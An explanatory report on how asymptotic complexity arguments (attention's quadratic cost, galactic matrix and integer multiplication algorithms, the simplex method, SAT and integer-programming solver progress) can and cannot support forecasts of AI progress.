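# When asymptotic complexity arguments are informative for forecasting AI progress

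## What a growth rate says and how it becomes a forecast

In computer science, asymptotic analysis describes how the time, memory or other resources a computation needs grow as its input gets larger. It gives the shape of the growth (in proportion to the size of the input, say, or to its square) and deliberately ignores the speed of any particular machine. Programmers use it to choose between methods, and theorists use it to sort problems into easy and hard ones. People also use it to forecast artificial intelligence. They take the growth rate of some computation that AI systems depend on and infer a limit on what those systems will do in practice. In this report, an "asymptotic argument" is an inference of that kind.

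*Context rot* (Lee, 2025), an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, uses the growth rate of a model's computing needs to make a forecast about AI progress. Large language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a model's context window is the most tokens it can consider at once. Before it produces a new token, a model of the usual design compares the latest token with every earlier one, an operation called attention. The work per token therefore rises as the session gets longer, and a session with ten times as many tokens takes about a hundred times the computing power. Context windows had grown from 4,096 tokens in 2022 to a million in early 2024, but Lee suspected that the trend toward longer tasks would hit fundamental limits of attention "relatively soon".

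The article's second argument is about accuracy. On one test of recall, GPT-4o's score fell from 99% on a short prompt to 70% on a prompt of 32,000 tokens. That is a measurement of how 2025 models behaved, and it would worry users of long contexts just as much if attention took no compute. Only the first argument is asymptotic. *Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) goes further with asymptotic reasoning, arguing from the computational complexity of running a language model that such models cannot carry out, or check, tasks beyond a certain complexity.

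Lee's prediction of "relatively soon" is hard to check because it has no date or quantity, and "suspect" could mean 55% or 90%. The forecasting platform Metaculus asks for questions that are "unambiguously resolvable", usually about whether some event will happen by some date, and its forecasters answer with a probability. An essay doesn't have to meet that standard, but a checkable version might be that there is a 70% chance that no company will, by the end of 2027, sell a model that reads ten million tokens in one request for under ten dollars. It would also help to name the trend that has to break. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* put the growth of context lengths at 30 times a year, so someone who predicts a stall should say how far below that rate counts as one. They would also have to show that the quadratic growth in computation makes the predicted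 outcome likely, which is harder.

### The notation

*Big Omicron and Big Omega and Big Theta* (Knuth, 1976) gave the definitions of asymptotic notation that computer scientists use today. Let n be the size of the input and g(n) the resources needed to process it.

- **O(f(n))**, "order at most f(n)", contains every g for which some positive constants C and n₀ satisfy |g(n)| ≤ C·f(n) whenever n ≥ n₀. Example: 5n + 40 is in O(n).
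- **Ω(f(n))**, "order at least f(n)", contains every g for which some such constants satisfy g(n) ≥ C·f(n) whenever n ≥ n₀. Example: 3n² is in Ω(n²), and in Ω(n) too.
- **Θ(f(n))**, "order exactly f(n)", contains every g that is in both. Example: 10n³ − 20n² + 1 is in Θ(n³).

The last example comes from lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare. The function never exceeds 10n³, and from n = 4 upward it never drops below 5n³, so the constants 5 and 10 with n₀ = 4 satisfy the definition.

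Because O is only an upper bound, 5n + 40 is in O(n²) as well as O(n). Knuth wrote the letter partly out of irritation at people who rejected a sorting method "because its running time is O(n²)", a description that also fits very fast methods. For the same reason, a forecast cannot rely on "attention is O(n²)" alone to show that long contexts require a lot of computation. The forecast needs Ω(n²) or Θ(n²), which the compare-with-everything procedure satisfies.

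Bounds can also apply to one method or to every possible method. *Experimental Analysis of Algorithms* (McGeoch, 2001) uses the problem of finding the r-th smallest of n numbers. A simple method picks the first number, splits the others into smaller and larger, and continues in whichever part holds the target. If the numbers are already in order and the target is the largest, each round eliminates only one number, and the method makes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, or 499,500 for a thousand numbers. This is its worst case, the input of a given size that needs the most comparisons. If the numbers come in random order, the average is only O(n). Any correct method has to look at every number at least once, so the problem itself has a lower bound of Ω(n). An upper bound on a problem therefore means that some algorithm takes at most this many steps, and a lower bound means that every algorithm, including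 those nobody has invented yet, takes at least this many.

Researchers later closed the gap between the two with a more elaborate method that takes O(n) time even in the worst case. McGeoch writes that people generally consider it too complicated and computationally demanding to use.

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time is in O(nᵏ) for some fixed k; sorting a list in about n log n steps is an example. It runs in exponential time if its running time grows like cⁿ for some c above 1, as when a program tries all 2ⁿ subsets of n items. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The standard example is the traveling salesman problem, finding the shortest tour through n cities. Lance Fortnow noted in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity,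 that the best exact algorithms for this problem still take roughly 2ⁿ time.

"NP-hard" doesn't mean "proven to take exponential time", though people often read it that way. The best lower bound that Princeton's textbook page *Intractability* lists for the traveling salesman problem is only n. Whether any NP-hard problem has a fast algorithm is the P versus NP question, which was still open when Fortnow wrote *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) in December. Many other lower bounds are conditional, meaning that they hold only if some unproved conjecture is true.

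### What the notation leaves out

If an algorithm's running time is Θ(n³), doubling a large input multiplies the amount of computation by about 8. In the MIT example, going from n = 100 to n = 200 multiplies it by 8.1, but going from n = 4 to n = 8 multiplies it by almost 12, because the dropped term, −20n², is still large relative to the total at that size. The definitions allow this because they place no condition on inputs smaller than n₀, and n₀ can be arbitrarily large.

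Growth rates also leave out constant factors. An algorithm that takes 10¹⁰⁰·n² steps runs in polynomial time, but Princeton calls it as useless in practice as an exponential one. Conversely, an exponential algorithm can be the better choice in practice. *Fast Exponential Algorithms* (Lipton, 2009) recalls a favorite saying of Alan Perlis, the first winner of the Turing Award, that for any polynomial-time algorithm there was an exponential one he would rather run. For example, at n = 100, an algorithm that takes n⁴ steps needs 100 million, while one that takes n·2^(n/10) steps needs about 102,000. The polynomial algorithm does not overtake the exponential one until n = 237, the crossover size for this pair. We can't tell from the growth rates alone whether inputs in practice are that large.

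Most published bounds also describe the worst case rather than typical inputs. The selection method above makes about half a million comparisons on the worst list of a thousand numbers, but only a few thousand on a shuffled one, so whether the worst case matters depends on which lists the method is given.

A correct count of operations can still give a badly wrong estimate of running time, because textbook analysis counts each elementary operation as one unit wherever the data are stored. On the computers that McGeoch described in 2001, reading a number from the fast memory next to the processor took 5 to 10 nanoseconds, reading it from main memory took 50 to 100, and reading it from a disk could take more than a million. In McGeoch's experience, it was not unusual for predicted running times to be off by a factor of a thousand or more.

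### What a budget buys

The constants cancel when we calculate how much a larger compute budget increases the feasible input size, so the answer depends only on the growth rate. Suppose a budget is just enough for inputs of size n, and it then grows by a factor of 100. If f(n) is the compute needed for inputs of size n, the new feasible size m satisfies f(m) = 100·f(n).

Suppose an algorithm needs f(n) operations on an input of size n, and available compute grows 100-fold. The largest feasible input then grows from n to m, where f(m) = 100·f(n). If f(n) = c·nᵏ, the constant c cancels and m = 100^(1/k)·n, so the feasible input grows by a factor of 100 for a linear algorithm, 10 for a quadratic one, and 4.6 for a cubic one. If f(n) = c·2ⁿ, the constant cancels again, but m = n + log₂ 100, so the feasible input grows by only about 6.6 units, whatever n was.

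The table below lists these gains next to absolute sizes. The sizes come from a University of Maryland table for a computer that performs a billion operations per second. The gains follow a calculation that Poole's *Understanding Time Complexity* reprints from Garey and Johnson's 1979 textbook on NP-completeness.

| Cost | Largest n in one second | Largest n in one year | Gain from 100 times the compute | Gain from 1,000 times the compute |
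|---|---|---|---|---|
| n | 1 billion | 3.2 × 10¹⁶ | × 100 | × 1,000 |
| n² | 32,000 | 180 million | × 10 | × 31.6 |
| n³ | 1,000 | 320,000 | × 4.64 | × 10 |
| n⁵ | 63 | 2,000 | × 2.5 | × 3.98 |
| 2ⁿ | 30 | 55 | + 6.64 | + 9.97 |

A year is about 32 million times as long as a second, but for an exponential-time algorithm the extra time only raises the largest solvable n from 30 to 55. Constant factors can hide the difference between growth rates when the time budget is small. A companion University of Maryland table compares running times of 10n⁵ and 2ⁿ/100. In one second, the two algorithms can solve problems of almost the same size, 40 and 37, but in a year they reach 1,300 and 61.

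Turning a growth rate into a forecast also requires an estimate of how fast available compute will grow. Suppose the compute people are able and willing to use on one task grows by a factor of g each year. If the task requires compute proportional to nᵏ, the feasible n grows by a factor of g^(1/k) each year, and multiplying n by M takes k·log M / log g years. Lee expected that AI companies would want more than 100 million tokens and that a human lifetime of experience would comfortably exceed a billion. A billion is a thousand times the million-token windows of 2024, so a session that long takes a million times the compute if compute scales quadratically with length. If compute per task doubles every year, the thousandfold increase in length takes about 20 years with quadratic scaling and about 10 with linear scaling. If compute per task grows tenfold every year, it takes 6 and 3 years respectively.

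So a quadratic cost, taken alone, doubles the time needed to reach a given length, compared with a linear cost. If compute doubles every year, the feasible length under a quadratic cost grows by about 41% a year, and nothing in the formula makes that growth level off. Under an exponential cost, the same growth in compute raises n by only one unit a year, which for most purposes is effectively a limit. A cost that is said to "scale terribly" is easily mistaken for one in the bottom row of the table when it belongs in the second.

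### Seven premises

An asymptotic argument about AI runs from "the cost of this computation grows at such a rate" to "AI systems will not do this particular thing, or not soon". An earlier essay, *Complexity no Bar to AI*, took apart a relative of it premise by premise, namely the argument that computational hardness will keep even very intelligent machines from having large effects on the world. For the more general inference, the conclusion follows if all of these hold:

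1. **The bound is true:** the cost of the computation does grow at least as fast as the argument assumes.
2. **The sizes that matter lie past the crossover:** the inputs people care about are large enough for the growth rate, and not the constants, to decide which method is cheaper.
3. **The inputs that occur are as hard as the bound assumes:** the texts, plans or problems that systems meet in use cost about as much as the worst case of the same size.
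4. **An exact answer is needed:** a cheaper answer that is approximate, or usually right, would not serve the purpose.
5. **The resource counted is the scarce one:** whatever the bound measures, such as arithmetic operations, is what actually limits the people who build and run the systems.
6. **No other route gives the same capability:** developers cannot get the same result from a different algorithm, a different design or a different way of posing the task.
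7. **Supply grows too slowly to cover the cost:** the money, hardware and efficiency available for the task will not increase fast enough to pay for the larger sizes by the date in question.

The argument works only if all seven premises hold, so it is weaker than it may look. A forecaster who gave each premise a 90% chance and treated them as independent should put only 48% on all seven. They probably aren't independent. For instance, an approximate method that uses little compute would count against premise 4 and often against premise 6 as well, so the figure is only a rough guide. The conclusion can also come true when a premise fails, for reasons unrelated to growth rates. For example, long contexts could stall because accuracy kept falling.

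Only premise 7 involves time, so any date in an asymptotic argument has to come from an estimate of supply. For attention, that means estimating how fast the compute available for a single session will grow, which cannot be derived from attention's quadratic scaling.

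## Constant factors and the size at which a faster algorithm wins

Anyone who knows four numbers can test premise 2, that the inputs people care about lie past the crossover size. Suppose the textbook method takes c·nᵃ steps and a newer one takes C·nᵇ steps, where b is smaller than a and C is larger than c. The costs are equal when c·nᵃ = C·nᵇ. Dividing both sides by c·nᵇ leaves n^(a−b) = C/c, so the crossover size is

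n = (C/c)^(1/(a−b)).

If the old method takes c·n^a operations and the new one takes C·n^b, with a > b, the new method is faster once n exceeds (C/c)^(1/(a−b)). The ratio C/c is the new method's overhead. Halving the gap a−b squares the crossover size.

| Gap a−b | Example | Crossover if C/c = 4 | If C/c = 10 | If C/c = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n² against n | 4 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.75 | n³ against n^2.25 | 6 | 22 | 464 |
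| 0.415 | n² against n^1.585 | 28 | 257 | 66,000 |
| 0.193 | n³ against n^2.807 | 1,300 | 155,000 | 2.4 × 10¹⁰ |
| 0.01 | n² against n^1.99 | 10⁶⁰ | 10¹⁰⁰ | 10²⁰⁰ |

The formula also applies to two parts of a single program. A program that takes 10,000n + n² steps is quadratic, but on inputs smaller than 10,000 the linear part accounts for most of the steps. Someone who argues that quadratic growth in computation will stop a technology therefore has to show that the quadratic part is already large at the sizes in question, or soon will be.

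### Matrix multiplication

Most of the arithmetic in neural networks is matrix multiplication. The product of two n×n matrices has n² entries, each a sum of n products, so the standard method takes n³ multiplications and nearly as many additions. Quanta Magazine's *AI Reveals New Possibilities in Matrix Multiplication* describes how the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way in 1969 to multiply two 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, but with more additions.

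The trick also works when the four entries of each matrix are themselves large blocks of numbers. It then uses one fewer block multiplication but 18 block additions instead of 4. This saves steps when the blocks are large, because the work of multiplying them grows with the cube of their size and the work of adding them only with the square. If every arithmetic operation counts as one step, one round of splitting takes 1.75n³ + 2.75n² steps, against 2n³ − n² for the standard method. The two counts are equal at n = 15.

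A program can split the blocks again, all the way down to single numbers. Each doubling of n then multiplies the work by 7 instead of 8, so the work grows as n^(log₂ 7), or about n^2.807. But the additions bring the total to about 7n^2.807. The formula puts the crossover near 670 when C/c = 7/2 and near 1,300 when C/c = 4, so raising the overhead by a seventh doubles the crossover size. Programmers avoid most of this overhead by splitting only a few times and finishing with the standard method.

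People have disagreed widely about how large matrices must be before Strassen's method becomes faster than the standard method. In a comment on Lipton's blog post *Galactic Algorithms* (2010), the computer scientist Michael Mitzenmacher wrote that students in an annual class programmed it and generally found a crossover size in the tens. Other commenters replied that the students were comparing it with a slow version of the standard method. A tuned version reads memory in an order that suits the processor and does several multiplications in one instruction, which can make it ten times as fast. If Strassen's method got no benefit from such tuning, the ratio of the two methods' constant factors, C/c, would be about 10, and one commenter calculated that the crossover would then be at 155,201. Ken Regan, Lipton's co-blogger, quoted a summary of a 2010 study in which a single round of splitting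 often didn't help until matrices were more than 1,000 on a side, and gained 10% or less at several thousand. The estimates thus ran from the tens to 155,000, although nobody disputed the algorithm's growth rate.

Some software for exact algebra, such as M4RI, a library for matrices of bits, uses Strassen's method on large matrices. Most numerical software uses the standard method, partly because Strassen's accumulates larger rounding errors. Weinstein (May 2026) wrote in *Will fast matrix multiplication ever be practical?* that fast methods still struggled to beat conventional ones in everyday computing.

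AI chips run the standard cubic method. Google's first Tensor Processing Unit, for example, was built around a grid of 65,536 units that each multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. In a 2023 talk at the Hot Chips conference, Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, attributed a roughly thousandfold gain in a single chip's AI performance over ten years to shorter number formats (a factor of 16), specialized instructions (12.5), better manufacturing (2.5), and skipping zeros (2). None of that gain came from a matrix multiplication algorithm with a lower exponent. On matrices 16,384 on a side, the width of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model, three rounds of Strassen's splitting would save at most a third of the multiplications.

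Theorists meanwhile kept lowering the exponent, ω. Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd reached about 2.376 in 1990, and refinements of their approach brought it to 2.371339 and then, in 2026, to 2.371177. If the 2026 algorithm merely doubled the constant factor, it would need fewer operations than its predecessor only on matrices with more than about 10^1,858 rows.

Nobody uses these algorithms, even though their exponent of 2.371 is far below 3. Rearranging the formula gives C/c = n^(a−b), the largest overhead a method can have and still be faster at size n. For n = 16,384, that is about 6.5 for Strassen's method and about 450 for the 2.371 algorithms. The real overhead of the 2.371 algorithms is vastly higher because of how they reach a low exponent. They start from an identity that computes several products together with a modest saving, then amplify the saving by combining the identity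 with itself many times, so the full saving appears only on astronomically large matrices.

In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the exponent is at most 2.25. That raises the largest tolerable overhead at n = 16,384 to about 1,450. But the proof doesn't construct an algorithm, and *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a review of the company's mathematical releases, notes that it gives "no competitive finite matrix size".

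Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, supplied an explicit algorithm by the end of that month. Like Strassen's, it rests on one fixed recipe for multiplying matrices of blocks, which a program applies over and over. The recipe has a parameter, here called k, and the exponent it can approach is

(3/2) · log(1 + 3/(k−1)) / log(1 + 2/k).

The exponent is exactly 3 at k = 2, no better than the standard method. It is about 2.69 at k = 3, 2.37 at k = 10 and 2.26 at k = 100, and it approaches 9/4 only as k grows without limit. For a fixed k, the construction gets close to its exponent only when it uses many variables, and the block size grows exponentially with the number of variables. With k = 10 and ten variables, one step of the construction produces blocks at least ten billion columns wide. A square matrix of that width, at one byte per entry, would fill a hundred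 million terabytes. Pass calls the algorithm "galactic", a term theorists use for algorithms whose crossover size is larger than any input that will ever occur.

On 24 November OpenAI proved the matching lower bound, so ω is exactly 9/4. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalled that colleagues were often extremely confident that it was 2. Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step, has checked this value, and Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) reports an independent rebuild of that check.

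*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains that OpenAI's manuscript also gives a bound for every finite size. Multiplying two n×n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions are not counted. At n = 16,384 the minimum is about 1.5 billion, and the standard method uses 4.4 trillion. So the theorem doesn't show that matrix multiplication has hit a floor, because it leaves room for a method with up to 2,900 times fewer multiplications at a size that AI companies use today. No known algorithm comes close to that, and Maier expects no change in practical computing.

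### Integer multiplication

Programmers did adopt algorithms with lower growth rates for multiplying whole numbers. The method taught in schools multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, so it takes about n² steps for n-digit numbers. Mathematicians believed for millennia that this was the fastest method, until Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student, found a faster one in 1960 (Murtagh 2026, *Mathematicians still don't know the fastest way to multiply numbers*).

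Karatsuba's method splits each number into a high half and a low half, a and b for one number and c and d for the other. The product needs ac, bd and the middle term ad + bc. Because ad + bc equals (a+b)(c+d) − ac − bd, the method needs three multiplications instead of four. With repeated splitting, the running time for n-digit numbers grows as n^(log₂ 3), about n^1.585.

The exponent gap for Karatsuba's method is 0.415, about twice Strassen's. With an overhead of 4, the formula predicts a crossover at 28. GMP, a library for arithmetic on large numbers, is close to that, switching to Karatsuba's at roughly 20 to 30 machine words of 64 bits, or about 400 to 600 decimal digits. Python switches at 70 of its internal 30-bit digits, about 630 decimal digits. GMP's developers set the switching point by measurement rather than theory, and ship a program that times the methods on each processor and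 records where one overtakes the other.

For still larger numbers, libraries use the fast Fourier transform (FFT), which converts the digits into a form that a program can multiply point by point before converting the result back. In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Strassen turned this into an algorithm that takes O(n log n log log n) steps. GMP switches to a version of it at several thousand words, around 100,000 decimal digits. Few programs multiply numbers that long, but those that compute π to a record number of digits do.

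Integer multiplication algorithms with lower growth rates than Schönhage–Strassen have not been useful in practice. Martin Fürer improved on the Schönhage–Strassen bound in 2007, and David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven reached O(n log n) in 2021. Their analysis applies only to numbers of at least 2^(1729¹²) bits, and that bit count itself has about 2 × 10³⁸ digits. They did not try to make this threshold small, so it is not a measured crossover, but nobody multiplies numbers with their algorithm.

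Most experts thought no integer multiplication algorithm could be asymptotically faster than n log n. An OpenAI paper dated September 2026 gives one that takes O(n·(log n)^(1−ε)) steps, where ε is 2^(−182), or about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵⁵. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, called the improvement "gobsmackingly enormous", disagreeing with people online who joked about how tiny it was. Fürer's improvement over the 1971 algorithm was smaller than a factor of log log n, and later ones, including Harvey's own, were much smaller. The new factor, (log n)^ε, eventually outgrows any power of log log n, however small ε is.

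The commenters and Harvey are both right, but about different sizes of n. For a number of 2⁶⁴ bits, more than any computer can store, log log n is 6, while (log n)^ε is about 1 + 7 × 10⁻⁵⁵. If the new algorithm has a constant-factor overhead of only 2, it becomes faster once log₂ n exceeds 2^(1/ε) = 2^(2^182).

*What AI math is like* (2026), a technical essay on the new algorithm, explains where the overhead comes from. The algorithm breaks a Fourier transform into small pieces and arranges them so that many run at once. It then does the simultaneous steps with Walsh transforms, which it can compute slightly faster than usual only when they are large and a huge number of them can share work.

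By 11 October, five days after OpenAI's release, human checkers had accepted a version with an ε of about 1.5 × 10⁻³, according to Big O Speedrun, a website that tracks such records. That is 10⁵² times the original ε, but with an overhead of 2, log₂ n would still have to exceed about 10¹⁹⁸ for the algorithm to be faster.

A larger improvement came in November, when OpenAI proved that a Fourier transform of N points needs N·(log N)^(1/2+o(1)) linear gates (additions and multiplications by constants), as Aaronson reported. This lowers the exponent of the logarithm by about one half, so the formula becomes log₂ N = (C/c)². An overhead of 4 would put the crossover at N = 65,536, an everyday size, and an overhead of 10 would put it at 2¹⁰⁰. These figures are far from predictions, because the o(1) hides a further factor that may be very large at any practical size. But with a gap this wide, whether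 the algorithm is useful depends on the constants, which engineers can work on.

### When galactic algorithms matter

Lipton described a galactic algorithm as one that nobody ever uses to compute anything, despite its wonderful asymptotic behavior, and credited Regan with the name. One example in his post comes from Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour, who showed that a large family of graph problems has polynomial-time algorithms. The constants are so big that David Johnson, an expert on NP-completeness, said a running time of n⁷⁰ would be preferable for any graph that fits in the known universe.

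Lipton gave four reasons to value such results anyway. Their techniques can be used in other, practical algorithms. Changes in computer hardware can make the results themselves practical. They can start a line of improvements that ends in something practical. And they can disprove a conjectured lower bound, which changes what researchers look for next. The integer multiplication result did this, as did the October 2026 algorithms for problems such as 3SUM (finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero). The first version of those algorithms, with an overhead of 4, would become the faster choice at about 10⁷⁵³ numbers.

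The best example of a galactic result that became practical is fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. Craig Gentry published the first such scheme in 2009. In the comments on that same post, a reader suggested it as a galactic algorithm, the cryptographer Jonathan Katz replied that somebody had already implemented it, and Lipton conceded the point. In the early implementation, the step that makes unlimited computation possible took about half an hour at the largest setting. Cryptographers then designed new schemes that did the same step in a fraction of a second, and in 2024 Apple released an iPhone feature that uses a simpler relative of these schemes to look up callers without learning their numbers. The gain came mostly from new mathematics, not from running Gentry's original scheme on better hardware.

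That success took about fifteen years, and the field has many algorithms that nobody ever ran. AI systems could shorten the delay, since they can search for better constants as well as better exponents. According to *What AI math is like*, most of the recent AI-discovered algorithms look galactic, but not all do.

A galactic algorithm counts against premise 1 of an asymptotic argument about AI, because the number of steps no longer has to grow as fast as the argument assumes. It doesn't lower the computing bill, because it is faster only on inputs too large to occur in practice. A forecaster who expects some task to stay expensive until 2030 because "every algorithm needs n² steps" can therefore be right about the expense even if the claim about algorithms is false.

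## Worst-case inputs, exact answers and problems solved anyway

Unlike galactic algorithms, which nobody runs despite their excellent growth rates, the simplex method is useful despite a terrible worst-case growth rate. Businesses have used it since the 1950s to plan production and transport, and its history is the best-known evidence against premise 3, the assumption that inputs in practice are about as hard as the worst case.

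### Linear programming

A linear program is the problem of finding the largest value of a linear function, such as a factory's profit, subject to linear limits, such as the hours and materials available. With two variables, each limit cuts the plane along a straight line, so the allowed points form a polygon, which generalizes to a d-dimensional solid with flat faces when there are d variables. If there is a best value, it occurs at some corner of the solid. The simplex method starts at one corner, moves along an edge to a neighboring corner with a better value, and repeats. The solid has no dents, so a corner without a better neighbor is the best one overall. Each move is called a "pivot step", and a pivot rule determines which edge to take when several would improve the value.

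Bach and Huiberts (2025) note in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* that the number of pivot steps the simplex method takes in practice grows roughly in proportion to the dimensions of the problem. In 1972 Klee and Minty constructed linear programs on which the number of steps grows exponentially. In their example, x₁ lies between 0 and 1, each later variable xⱼ lies between ε·xⱼ₋₁ and 1 − ε·xⱼ₋₁ for some ε below 1/2, and the goal is to maximize the last variable. With d variables, the allowed region is a slightly squashed cube with 2ᵈ corners.

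With two variables and ε = 1/4, the corners are (0, 0), (1, 1/4), (1, 3/4) and (0, 1). A pivot rule that always takes the lowest-numbered improving direction visits them in that order, although a single edge leads from the first corner to the last. With d variables it visits all 2ᵈ corners, although one edge would still be enough. At d = 50 the rule takes about 10¹⁵ steps, or two weeks at a billion steps per second.

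Theorists later found similar examples for almost every major pivot rule. According to *Escaping Degeneracy by Following Shadow Edges* (2026), it was still an open question in October 2026 whether any rule guarantees a polynomial number of steps.

In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan proved that the ellipsoid method solves every linear program in polynomial time. The method draws an ellipsoid around the region that must contain the answer, checks the center, discards the half that cannot contain the answer, and draws a smaller ellipsoid around the rest. In the standard version, each step shrinks the volume by a fraction of about 1/(2d), where d is the number of variables. With a thousand variables, that is 0.05%, so shrinking the ellipsoid tenfold in every direction takes about 4.6 million steps, each of which updates a table of a million numbers. The volume shrinks at the same slow rate whatever the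 input, so the method is no faster on easy problems.

*The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) records that no implementation of the ellipsoid method has performed satisfactorily in practice, despite serious attempts. People who wanted to solve large problems went back to versions of the simplex method, giving up the polynomial guarantee. Tim Roughgarden used this episode to open a Stanford course on the limits of worst-case analysis. Roughgarden (2014), in *Three Motivating Examples*, complains that the theory both misjudges a great algorithm and implicitly recommends a worse one. (Interior-point methods, which date from the 1980s, are polynomial and also fast in practice, so a polynomial guarantee is no handicap either.)

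### Why the simplex method is fast

Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng offered the most influential explanation in 2001, called smoothed analysis. An opponent who knows the algorithm picks any linear program, and random noise with standard deviation σ then changes every number in it. The smoothed complexity is the average running time over the noise, for the worst program the opponent could have picked. With σ = 0 this is worst-case analysis, and with a very large σ the program is pure noise. A small σ shows whether hard programs are common or so isolated that a slight change would make them easy.

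Spielman and Teng's 2001 bound on the simplex method, for d variables and n constraints, was proportional to σ^(−30)·d^55·n^86. In 2025, Bach and Huiberts reduced it to σ^(−1/2)·d^(11/4)·(log n)^(7/4) and proved that no simplex method can have a better exponent for σ than −1/2. For 100 variables, 1,000 constraints and σ = 0.01, leaving out constant factors, the first bound gives about 10^428 steps and the second about 10⁸. Real solvers would probably need hundreds or thousands. Smoothed analysis therefore gives a reason to expect polynomial behavior, but it is useless for estimating how long a given program will take.

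Smoothed analysis also may not give the right reason for the simplex method's speed in practice. *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (Bach, Black and colleagues, 2025) points out that fewer than 0.1% of the entries in a typical practical linear program are nonzero, while the noise makes all of them nonzero. If noise is added only to the nonzero entries, the simplex method with the lowest-numbered rule still takes exponentially many steps on the Klee–Minty example. The theory also predicts faster solving when the data are noisier, but the manuals of commercial solvers recommend the highest precision available. Real data also don't tolerate much noise. In one standard test problem, changing some coefficients by 0.1% makes the original solution violate a constraint by 150% on average.

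Bach and colleagues explain the simplex method's speed in practice by how solvers work. Solvers accept answers that violate constraints by up to about one part in a million, and the major ones add random changes of roughly that size to the constraint limits or the objective. Bach and colleagues proved that a simplex method with such changes takes a polynomial number of steps on well-scaled problems. They then checked a standard library of test problems and found that most have the bounded shape the proof requires. The proof still assumes exact arithmetic and a pivot rule that theorists favor because it is easy to analyze. If the explanation is right, premise 4 is also involved, because the solver gains its speed from being allowed small errors.

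Users knew by the 1950s that the simplex method was fast. An example on which it takes exponential time came in 1972. The first persuasive explanation of its speed came in 2001, and researchers were still disputing that explanation in 2025. Anyone who had plotted running times against problem size in 1960 and extended the line would have forecast better than someone who reasoned from the theorems of 1972 or 1979.

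### Satisfiability and integer programming

Unlike linear programming, satisfiability (SAT) has no known polynomial algorithm, so it helps test whether the simplex case is special. A SAT instance is a list of clauses about true-or-false variables, such as "A or not B or C", and the question is whether some assignment makes every clause true. SAT is NP-hard even in the form called 3-SAT, where every clause has three parts, and trying every assignment of n variables takes 2ⁿ attempts. Engineers use SAT for tasks such as checking chip designs. According to *Relating Complexity-theoretic Parameters with SAT Solver Performance* (2017), modern solvers routinely handle real instances with millions of variables.

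Most of these solvers use a method called conflict-driven clause learning. The solver guesses a value for one variable and works out which values this forces for other variables. When it hits a contradiction, it finds the combination of guesses responsible, adds a clause that forbids it, and jumps back to the guess that needs changing. A single learned clause can rule out an enormous number of assignments.

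Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, measured how much of the improvement in SAT solving came from methods and how much from computers. They ran three old solvers and three recent ones on a 1999 PC with a 467 MHz Pentium III running Linux, and on a 2019 server. Both machines used the same 200 instances, with a limit of 900 seconds and 512 MB of memory for each.

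| Solver | Year | Solved on 1999 hardware | Solved on 2019 hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 1996 | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff | 2001 | 48 | 71 |
| siege | 2003 | 37 | 93 |
| Best of the old three on each instance | | 87 | 124 |
| Glucose | 2016 | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL | 2019 | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 | 2019 | 77 | 195 |
| Best of the new three on each instance | | 124 | 198 |

Twenty years of hardware progress raised the number of instances the old solvers finished from 87 to 124, and twenty years of new methods produced the same gain on the old machine. Fichte and colleagues judged this a narrow win for the methods because the new solvers did better individually. The exact tie shouldn't carry much weight, because they chose the 200 instances partly to give old solvers a chance, and other researchers had already used the set to tune solvers. The size of the combined effect is harder to attribute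 to the choice of instances. Fichte and colleagues also ran Donald Knuth's reimplementations of successive generations of the method. On the 2019 server, Knuth's plain backtracking solver finished 4 instances and the version with clause learning finished 98.

Integer programming is linear programming in which some variables must be whole numbers. For example, an airline can't assign 2.4 crews to a flight. This requirement makes the problem NP-hard. A solver first ignores the requirement. If a variable comes out as 2.4, the solver splits the problem into one version where that variable is at most 2 and another where it is at least 3. It keeps splitting, and discards any branch that provably can't beat the best answer so far. In the worst case, the number of branches grows exponentially.

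*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) compared the best commercial solvers from around 2001 with the best from 2020. Hardware had become about 20 times faster. On instances that both generations could solve within a day, better algorithms added a factor of about 9 for linear programs and about 50 for integer programs, for total speedups of roughly 180 and 1,000. The bigger change was that many more problems became solvable in practice. Of 240 instances in a 2017 benchmark library, the old solvers couldn't finish 149 within 24 hours even on a modern computer. The new solvers averaged 104 seconds on them.

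Most of the gain came from searching fewer branches. One instance needed 687,056 branches with the old software and 915 with the new. Another went from 28,354 branches to one. Its running time fell from 32 hours on an old PC to under three seconds on a new PC.

These figures are biased in both directions. Koch and colleagues left out instances that the 2020 solvers couldn't finish in six hours, and developers had tuned the new solvers on some of the same test libraries, so the comparison probably favors the new software. But the factor of 50 excludes every instance the old software couldn't solve. Depending on the time limit and the penalty for unfinished instances, the same data give speedups from 37 to 8,125. The July 2026 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* puts the gain since the early 2000s at three to six orders of magnitude, including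 hardware, and reports continuing progress as solvers make better use of graphics processors.

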